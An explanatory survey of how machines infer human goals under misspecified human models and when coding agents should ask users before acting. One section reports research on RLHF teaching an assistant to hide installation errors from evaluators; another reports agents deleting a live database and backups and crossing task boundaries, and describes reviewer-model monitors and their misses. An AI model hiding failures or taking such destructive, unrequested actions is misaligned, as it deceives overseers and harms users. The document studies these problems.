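Training a reward model on people's choices assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Every method of inferring goals from choices needs a similar assumption, since a choice is evidence about a goal only if the goal affects the choice. A machine can average over a full posterior on a person's goals and still be certainty equivalent about how the person chooses, because it treats its model of the human as true.

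### The Boltzmann model

The most common human model is the Boltzmann model. If Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to someone with goal θ, the probability that this person chooses a is:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, θ))

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more likely. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person's behavior approaches always choosing the best action, or choosing evenly among those tied for best. (In the off-switch game's formula, a larger β instead makes choices more random.) The usual preference model in RLHF is the same formula applied to two answers, with β = 1.

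Suppose an assistant books travel for someone who prefers either planes or trains, with equal probability, and the preferred option is worth 1 point more. If the assistant assumes β = 1, it expects the person to book the preferred option 73% of the time. After three plane bookings in a row, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the person prefers planes to 95%. With β = 5, it rises to over 99.9999%. But if the booking site preselects the plane and the person never changes the default, the bookings carry no information about the preference, and the probability should still be 50%. The assistant is then far too confident, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly, because its model of the person ignores the default.

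A badly chosen β can cause the same problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to the person improves reward inference compared with a default of 1, and that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. The probability that the model assigns to a mistake under the true goal falls exponentially as β rises, so at a high β a single mistake counts as strong evidence against that goal. RLHF normally uses a single β for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each comparison.

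Adjusting β doesn't help much when people's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different kinds of irrationality and compared inference under the correct human model with inference under a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and the irrationality sometimes made goals easier to infer. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

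### When no action can correct the robot

An inaccurate human model can also leave people unable to tell a robot what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the fourth. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

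The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone and makes no mistakes. Someone who wants the wide shape must then place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so the robot gives each a probability of 1/2. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b and the person places a block at the side, the posterior is:

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

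The robot's belief can't go higher than this, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational person. If b = 0.25, the belief reaches at most 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top rather than at the side, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds the missing side block. Whenever b is below 1/3, someone who wants the wide shape gets the tall one wherever they put their block.

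The robot can remove the ceiling by treating the person's action as a deliberate signal. It reasons in three steps:

1. It imagines a naive robot that assumes the person acts as if alone, and that sometimes picks the worse response by chance.
2. For each goal, it works out which action would get the best result from the naive robot.
3. It assumes that the real person chose their action in this way, and infers the goal from it.

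Suppose b = 0.25 and the naive robot chooses its own actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A person who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 from placing a block on top and 1.20 from placing it at the side, because a block on top removes the naive robot's doubt. A person who wants the wide shape can expect 0.80 from the side and −0.24 from the top. A block on top therefore signals the tall shape, and one at the side signals the wide shape. If the person also reasons this way, they and the robot always build the right shape.

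Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one action that signals it and no other goal. Using that signal must also let the person and the robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof covers only these games and assumes that both the person and the robot are perfectly rational.

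The main objection to this method is that it replaces one assumption about people with another. The table shows the average score, out of a maximum of 2, in the block example with b = 0.25.

| | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes the person acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot reads actions as signals | 1.25 | 2 |

The signal-reading robot makes mistakes when someone who wants the tall shape happens to place the side block first. In this example, it does better overall only if more than a third of people signal.

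*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, a robot that looks for signals that aren't there never does better than one that misses real signals. If the person acts as if alone, a robot that assumes so already responds as well as possible, so looking for signals can't improve the result. If the same robot instead faces a person who signals, the result is at least as good as with the person who acts as if alone, because people signal only when it helps.

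They also used data from 60 people who crossed a grid with three colors of tile, where each color was either safe or lost them points. Some of the people knew that a learner would watch their path. A robot that assumed the paths were meant to teach was no better at inferring the safe colors from these people than a robot that didn't, and it was significantly worse with people who were not teaching. One likely reason is that people vary, since the model that didn't assume teaching was a better fit for 30% of those who were meant to teach.

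Lazarski and Fisac reply that reading signals gives people more control over the robot, even if the assumption is inaccurate. In the block example, anyone who knows the convention can get either shape from the robot that reads signals, but someone who wants the wide shape can't get it from the other robot. This argument is good for a robot that people use often enough to learn the convention, but weaker for one they are using for the first time.

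### When the person is still learning

The Boltzmann model also assumes that people know how much each option is worth to them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who have to find out by trying the options. In its experiments, a simulated person chooses among four options with unknown chances of a reward. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option, and the robot selects that option or another one. Only the person sees whether it brings a reward, so the robot has to learn from the suggestions.

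Suppose someone tries a good restaurant on a bad night and stops suggesting it. A robot that assumes this person already knows the best restaurant will keep choosing the one they suggest most often, so they never find out that the first one is good. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and a person can get stuck this way forever. In a version of the problem where the robot can act without waiting for a suggestion, a robot that models the person as still learning first tries the options on their behalf, then watches which one they favor and sticks with it.

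The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the person learns | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay or switch: repeats an option only if it just brought a reward | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
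| Upper credible limit: favors uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to optimal without help | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the fact that the human was learning, four of the five learners did worse with its help than without it. The stay-or-switch learner gained the most from a robot with the right model. This learner's rule works poorly without help, but the robot can help it because each suggestion the learner makes reveals whether the last round brought a reward. The Gittins learner had little to gain, and training found only an approximately optimal policy for the robot.

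The wrong model of learning can also do harm. The greedy learner benefited only from a robot trained for greedy learners. But that robot also helped the stay-or-switch, Thompson sampling and upper-credible-limit learners, so a human model can sometimes work for learners it doesn't describe. These learners are all simple algorithms, and Chan and colleagues did not test the robots with people.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

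In RLHF, the standard human model assumes that evaluators see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they don't. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. An evaluator who finds no message in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid an error or never tried to install the software.

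Suppose half of all installations fail. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. An evaluator who thinks a missing message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt will score it −3. RLHF treats this score as the true value of what happened. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while showing them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. The assistant learns to hide errors, although hiding them is actually worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.

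Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gets a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate its results. In overjustification, the opposite problem, the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, it might write long logs that the user doesn't want, because the evaluator would assume from a short log that the assistant had skipped the work. Suppose a policy is optimal for the evaluator's feedback but not for the true reward. Lang and colleagues prove that it must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that the feedback ranks lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

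A more accurate model of the human helps, but not always. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew exactly what the evaluator would believe found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has turned off error messages, so the feedback determines only an average of the rewards for these two cases and is consistent with reward functions that favor hiding errors.

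Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback determines the goal, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, so a good point estimate of those beliefs is enough. When the feedback doesn't determine the goal, several goals remain possible even if the model of the human is exactly right.

### Does averaging over human models help?

A machine can also assign probabilities to several models of the human and average over them. Suppose the travel assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to the person always accepting the preselected plane, and 0.8 to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. After three plane bookings, the probability that the person prefers planes is 70%, compared with 95% under the Boltzmann model alone. After ten, it falls to 54%, compared with 99.995% under the Boltzmann model alone. It falls because someone who sometimes makes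 mistakes would probably have booked a train by then, so this person is probably just accepting whatever is preselected.

For a single booking, the assistant would choose the plane in every case. But suppose a flight pass is worth 1 to someone who prefers planes and −5 to someone who prefers trains. Buying it is worthwhile only if the probability that the person prefers planes is above 83%. After three bookings, an assistant with one human model would buy the pass, and one that averages over both models would not.

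*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to the choices of language models. It estimates a joint posterior over preferences and the parameters that turn them into choices, then averages over those parameters. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that infers β together with the goal. A low β suggests that none of the robot's candidate goals explains the person's behavior well, so the robot can discard that input.

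De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, tested whether it helps to infer people's biases while advising them. Simulated people planned a day trip from 100 sights, and about half of them refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 meters from their current route. A rejected suggestion could mean that the person disliked the sight or that it was too far away. The assistant kept a posterior over each person's tastes and biases. After 11 interactions, it did significantly better than both a version that assumed everyone had the bias and a version that assumed nobody did.

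Inferring biases also worked better than making fixed assumptions about them in a stock-management task, where simulated people overestimated or underestimated demand. They earned an average total reward of 185.5 with the assistant and 123.7 without it. A system that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6. But the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant used, and De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when people have a kind of bias that the assistant's model doesn't include.

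Another study suggests that inferring how people choose may not be enough unless the machine also plans to learn. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a design or a piece of code. A user may reject a good suggestion because it would take too much effort to check. In their simulations, the probability that the user accepts is:

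1 / (1 + exp(−κ(G − ρd²)))

G is how much the change would improve the result for the user, d is the size of the change, ρ measures how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes, and κ measures how consistently the user responds. The assistant has a posterior over ρ, κ and the user's goal.

When changes were hard to evaluate, an assistant that used the population's average for ρ and κ reached the user's goal in 20% of 200 runs. Inferring them for each user raised this only to 21.5%, because the assistant considered just one suggestion at a time. An assistant that planned two suggestions ahead, and accounted for what it would learn from the user's response to the first, succeeded in 51.5%. In a separate task, planning two steps ahead succeeded in 81.5% of runs when the assistant accounted for this learning and 55.5% when it did not. The more complex planner did not improve results when changes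 were easy to evaluate.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the user will probably reject the suggestion that reveals most about ρ. With their example parameters, the user would accept it only about 17% of the time. An assistant that tries to maximize immediate acceptance will avoid such suggestions.

The evidence from real people is less encouraging. In the grid experiment, Milli and Dragan gave the signal-reading robot a human model that mixed signaling with acting as if alone. The mixture predicted people's moves much better, but the robot was no better at inferring the safe colors. They use a constructed example to show that a human model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. In the example, the robot's prior gives two goals equal probability, although two-thirds of the people have the second one, and the errors in the less accurate human model partly cancel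 the error in the prior. With the right prior, the more accurate model would also infer goals better.

### What behavior alone can't reveal

To average over human models, a machine needs a prior over them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone can't supply one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. Even an observer who knows everything the person would do in every situation can't separate the two. If someone always travels by plane, there are at least three explanations:

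- They like planes and choose what they like.
- They dislike planes and always choose what they like least.
- They travel by plane whatever they want.

Every reward function fits the behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. To average over planners, the machine has to calculate:

P(behavior | R) = Σ P(behavior | R, p) · P(p), summed over every planner p

This sum is undefined without a prior P(p), and no amount of behavior determines that prior.

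Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving simpler explanations a higher probability, a common solution to this kind of problem, doesn't work here, because explanations like the three above are among the simplest. They argue that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex, although they don't prove it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no complexity. If a prior gave every planner-reward pair and its reverse equal weight, the mean reward would be zero for every action, so a machine that averaged over the pairs would have no reason to prefer any action.

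The machine therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and their judgments often agree. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because an answer is also behavior, and the machine still has to assume how answers relate to wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions will be enough, with the rest learned from data, and the result doesn't rule this out.

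*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem in a much simpler setting. A person chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the person overlooks half of all successes, and the options succeed 80% and 40% of the time. This person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer that considers both explanations possible cannot tell which is true, however long it watches.

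An experiment can sometimes distinguish biased people from unbiased ones. People with confirmation bias discount the failures of an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person's initial trust is strong enough, a long enough run of failures makes the observer's chance of error as small as required. The test can't detect the bias of someone who overlooks half of all successes, because that person notices every failure, as an unbiased person does. It also requires the observer to give people bad results on purpose.

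## When should a language-model agent ask instead of acting on its best guess?

A language-model agent learns what its user wants mainly from a written instruction, which often has more than one plausible reading. The agent should ask which reading is right if the expected loss from acting immediately is greater than the expected loss from asking first, including the time and attention the question takes. In recent tests, coding agents often guessed instead, and whether they acted depended little on how much damage a wrong guess could do.

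### How an agent loses the other readings

An agent scaffold, also called a harness, runs the language model in a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model the instruction, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a file.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the model's text and the result to the record.
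4. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task, asks a question or reaches a limit.

In the second step, the model calculates a probability for every word it could write next. Only the chosen words go into the record, so the next step starts without the alternatives or their probabilities.

An incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how acting on a best guess can go wrong. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

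Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to the user meaning the server and 0.4 to the user meaning their own computer. If it then writes that it will delete the old branches on the server, the next step receives that sentence but not the 0.4. A scaffold that always picks the most likely words is therefore close to certainty equivalent. One that samples words according to their probabilities is more like Thompson sampling, except that the agent may never sample another interpretation.

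The instruction stays in the record, so the agent can still notice the other reading at a later step. But the record also contains the agent's earlier text, which supports the reading it has already chosen. A scaffold could avoid this by having the model write down each plausible reading with its probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) discuss a more ambitious proposal in which every component of an agent passes on a full probability distribution. They found no agent that works this way in the 120 papers at the core of their survey.

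A wrong reading can do much more damage than deleting a few branches. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes an incident at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's test environment, but the instruction didn't confine it to that environment. The agent deleted the live database and its backups.

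### Why errors don't simply multiply

If an agent takes 20 steps and each one succeeds independently with probability 0.95, all 20 succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real steps aren't independent, because each one builds on the steps before it. Suppose the agent can fail only by misreading the instruction, which it does 5% of the time, and that a misreading makes every step fail. Each step is still 95% reliable, but all 20 now succeed 95% of the time.

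For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two successes. If both steps are 95% reliable, the probability that both succeed is 90.25% when ρ = 0, about 92.6% when ρ = 0.5 and 95% when ρ = 1. A negative correlation would reduce the probability below 90.25%.

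Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps therefore underestimated overall reliability after the first few steps. The multiplication also ignores agents' ability to repair some mistakes, such as opening the wrong file.

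If a single misreading causes most of an agent's failures, asking one question at the start can prevent them. Checking the agent's confidence at each later step may not help, because every step can follow correctly from the wrong reading.

### The rule for asking

Suppose deleting a folder is right under the likelier reading of an instruction and wrong under the other. The likelier reading has probability p. A correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c in the user's time. If the user always answers correctly, the agent's options are worth:

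- Delete without asking: p − (1 − p)L
- Ask, then delete only if the user wants it: p − c
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than deleting immediately when (1 − p)L > c. The left side is the value of the information, meaning the expected loss that the answer would prevent, and c is the loss from asking.

If p = 0.9, L = 50 and c = 0.2, deleting without asking is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and asking is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the user can undo a wrong deletion, so that L falls to 1, deleting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than asking is worth.

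The chance of a misreading is 10% in both cases, so an agent that considered only this chance would treat them alike. With L = 50, the agent should ask if the chance is above 0.4%, but with L = 1, only if it is above 20%. Lin and colleagues make the same point more generally. They define the advantage of an intervention as the expected utility if it happens minus the expected utility if the agent continues, and note that two agents with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easily they can recover.

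The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through already, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them what they want may not reveal it, and the agent has to read the logs.

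Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the files, records or test runs reveal everything the instruction leaves out. Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence helped but didn't close the gap. In many failures, the agent never opened the relevant record, or it fixed the reported case without noticing the general problem behind it.

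### Systems that decide when to ask

KnowNo, a robot system introduced by Ren and colleagues in 2023, asks a person for help if it can't narrow its options down to one. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold based on past decisions whose right answers are known. Suppose a designer has 99 such decisions and wants the robot's shortlist to contain the right action at least 90% of the time. The designer lists the probabilities that the robot's language model gave to the right actions, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, the robot shortlists every option with a probability of at least 0.25. It asks for help when the options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because two make the shortlist, and acts when they have probabilities of 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, because only one does.

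The 90% guarantee holds only if new decisions resemble the past ones. Lin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a step depends on what the agent did earlier, so a designer would need to calibrate on whole tasks. The threshold in this example is also the same for moving a cup as for throwing it away, even though the stakes differ.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) note in *ReDAct* that KnowNo has to score every possible action, which can take too much computation when there are many. Their system hands difficult decisions to a stronger model instead of a person. A small, cheap model first reasons about the situation and proposes an action. ReDAct then calculates an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the words in that action. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. The researchers set the threshold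 so that the small model would hand over about five decisions per task.

The table shows results for one pair of models on 400 ALFWorld tasks. The uncertainty score is the average negative log-probability of the words in the proposed action.

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, handing over at random | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Small model, handing over when uncertain | 79.0% | $15.39 |
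| Large model alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

ReDAct matched the large model at less than a third of the cost, while handing over only about 15% of decisions. But handing over decisions at random produced most of the same gain. Using uncertainty to choose which decisions to hand over did 3 points better, which is within the margin of error, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that it was better in every combination they tested. In a second environment, where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door, ReDAct completed 95% of tasks with GPT-5.2 as the large model, while GPT-5.2, the strongest model, completed 99% on its own.

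The uncertainty score predicted mistakes only moderately well. In a preliminary test with 2,411 steps, a wrong action had a higher score than a right one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same score for the model's reasoning did worse, at 62%. One problem is that these scores measure uncertainty about words, so a score can be high because "delete" and "remove" are both likely, even when either word would lead to the same action.

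Handing a task to a stronger model helps when the smaller model lacks ability or knowledge. If the instruction is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, because a stronger model also can't tell which folder the user had in mind if nothing in the record shows it.

Some methods try to choose the best question by maximizing expected information gain. If H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the unknown θ, which measures how spread out they are, the gain from a question is:

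H(θ) − Σ P(answer) · H(θ | answer), summed over every possible answer

Choosing the question that yields the most information can favor one that hardly matters. Suppose an agent thinks a report is equally likely to need sorting by date or by name, and the wrong order carries a loss of 0.1. The agent is also 90% sure that it should delete a folder, and a wrong deletion carries a loss of 50. Asking about the report yields 1 bit of information, while asking about the folder yields only 0.47 bits. But asking about the report prevents an expected loss of 0.05, compared with 5 for the folder.

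Methods for coding agents can avoid part of this problem by looking at what a program does. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs and bases its questions on any differences in their behavior. *CONTRA* also looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behavior. This rules out questions whose answers make no difference, but it doesn't measure how much each difference matters. Like an ensemble, ClarifyGPT can miss an ambiguity if all its programs make the same assumption.

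### How coding agents handle unclear instructions

Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents could act without anyone's approval. An agent crossed a boundary if it acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required. The table shows results for five combinations of scaffold and model, as percentages of all runs.

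| Scaffold and model | Did only what was intended | Crossed a boundary | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most clean successes but also crossed the most boundaries, because it almost always acted. All five combinations crossed boundaries more often than they succeeded cleanly. If crossing a boundary does as much harm as a clean success does good, they all did more harm than good on these tasks, apart from any benefit from their questions.

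An unclear target caused the most trouble. In runs where the agent acted, the rate of clean success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but they acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would affect a contained one (65.5%). By the rule for asking, higher stakes should make a large difference when an instruction is ambiguous and none when it is perfectly clear. Three of the four levels of target clarity were ambiguous, so the difference should have been much larger than 1.5 points.

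This is good evidence that these agents didn't weigh the stakes properly, although newer models may do better. Ji and colleagues also used only two levels of potential damage, a weaker test than the four levels of target clarity.

The scaffold also affects whether an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex scaffold but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, for example by offering it as an explicit tool. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20,160 runs with five models and four scaffolds. When instructions were unclear or incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one scaffold and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

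Huang and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the instructions for 48 tasks. With full instructions, the agents completed 76.5% of the tasks without breaking any restrictions. This fell to 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. The researchers estimate that the success rate would have been 36.6% if every agent that asked had received the full instructions.

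When the instruction left out a restriction, the agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but they broke the missing restriction in every task they finished. Giving full instructions to the agents that asked would have raised the success rate only from 0% to 3.2%, which implies that they asked in roughly 4% of these runs. It is hard to blame the agents entirely, because an instruction may give no sign that a restriction is missing, whereas a missing goal is obvious. So users shouldn't rely on agents to ask about restrictions that the users forgot to mention.

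When agents do ask, the answers can help a lot. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software tasks based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client only before it started writing code. The table shows how often the finished software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
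|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so these results show how much asking can help, not whether agents choose to ask. A second model checked each of the simulated client's answers for accuracy and completeness, so real clients would probably be less helpful. Even with these checks, agents misunderstood some answers. Across the nine models, agents later answered incorrectly on about 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

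Data from ordinary use are more favorable to agents than the tests of unclear instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval for an action.

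These figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right times. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have affected the results. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying conversations.

### What asking costs

An agent that asks about every action wastes its user's time. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include 8 irreversible ones. If each question counts as a loss of 0.2, asking about all 1,000 actions loses 200, while asking about only those 8 loses 1.6. But some reversible actions are still hard to undo, so an agent that asked only about irreversible ones would skip some questions worth asking.

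People also tend to stop reading approval requests when they get them frequently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

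The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, so the true rate may be higher. The result still matters because the decision rule assumed that the user always answers correctly. In the example with L = 50, suppose the user approves every correct deletion but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 − 0.2 = −3.62. If the user catches only 5%, asking is worth −4.05, slightly better than the −4.1 for deleting without asking. The user has to catch more than 86% of wrong deletions for asking to be better than doing nothing.

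The way an agent asks may make a large difference to how often users object. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. A question such as "Should I delete the branches on your computer or on the server?" also has the advantage that a user can't answer it by clicking "approve".

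Another way to save the user's attention is to have a second model review the agent's actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic reports that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so it has to interpret the instruction itself instead of accepting the agent's interpretation. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

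However, the reviewing model can misread an instruction in the same way as the agent. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

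The rule for asking also depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a task.

An agent that overestimates its accuracy will skip the questions it most needs to ask. In the example with L = 50, it should act without asking only if the chance of a misreading is below 0.4%. An agent that is 99.9% confident but right only 90% of the time will delete the folder and lose 4.1 on average. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.4%, a developer would need to see about 750 similar decisions in a row without a mistake. If the user can undo the deletion, reducing the loss from a mistake to 1, the limit rises to 20%, and 14 decisions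 without a mistake are enough.

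## What does averaging over uncertainty cost in computation?

A machine that averages over uncertainty has to represent the possibilities, work out how well each action would do under each of them, and plan for anything it might learn before a later choice. The computation needed for the first two tasks grows roughly in proportion to the number of possibilities, and both have fast approximations. The computation needed for the third can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so practical systems look only a step or two ahead or do most of the planning during training.

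### What several models cost

Averaging sometimes takes no extra computation. When only the mean reward matters, a single network trained with squared error can learn it directly. A developer needs more than the mean to penalize uncertain answers or decide whether to collect more data.

The most expensive way to measure uncertainty is to train K complete models. Cheaper designs take advantage of how a reward model is built. Nearly all its parameters are in the backbone, which turns an answer into a list of d numbers called features. A small final part, the head, turns those features into a score. Hahami and colleagues describe ensembles in which K heads share one backbone, and a Bayesian last layer, which has one head with a probability distribution over its weights. If φ is the list of features and the weights have mean m and covariance matrix S, the score has:

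- mean mᵀφ
- variance φᵀSφ

The matrix S has d² entries, so the variance takes one pass through the backbone and then about d² multiplications.

Developers can also average the weights of K trained models into one. The merged model takes no more computation to run than a single model, but it doesn't show how much the K models disagree. The table lists the computational requirements for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 features and single-layer heads.

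| Design | Training | Numbers to store | Scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 run | 7 billion | 1 pass |
| Five complete models | 5 runs | 35 billion | 5 passes |
| Five models with averaged weights | 5 runs | 7 billion | 1 pass |
| Five heads on one backbone | 1 run, plus the heads | 7 billion, plus 20,000 | 1 pass, plus 20,000 multiplications |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 run, plus a pass over the data | 7 billion, plus 17 million | 1 pass, plus 17 million multiplications |

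A pass through the backbone takes about 7 billion multiplications per token (a word or part of a word), so a Bayesian last layer adds negligible work.

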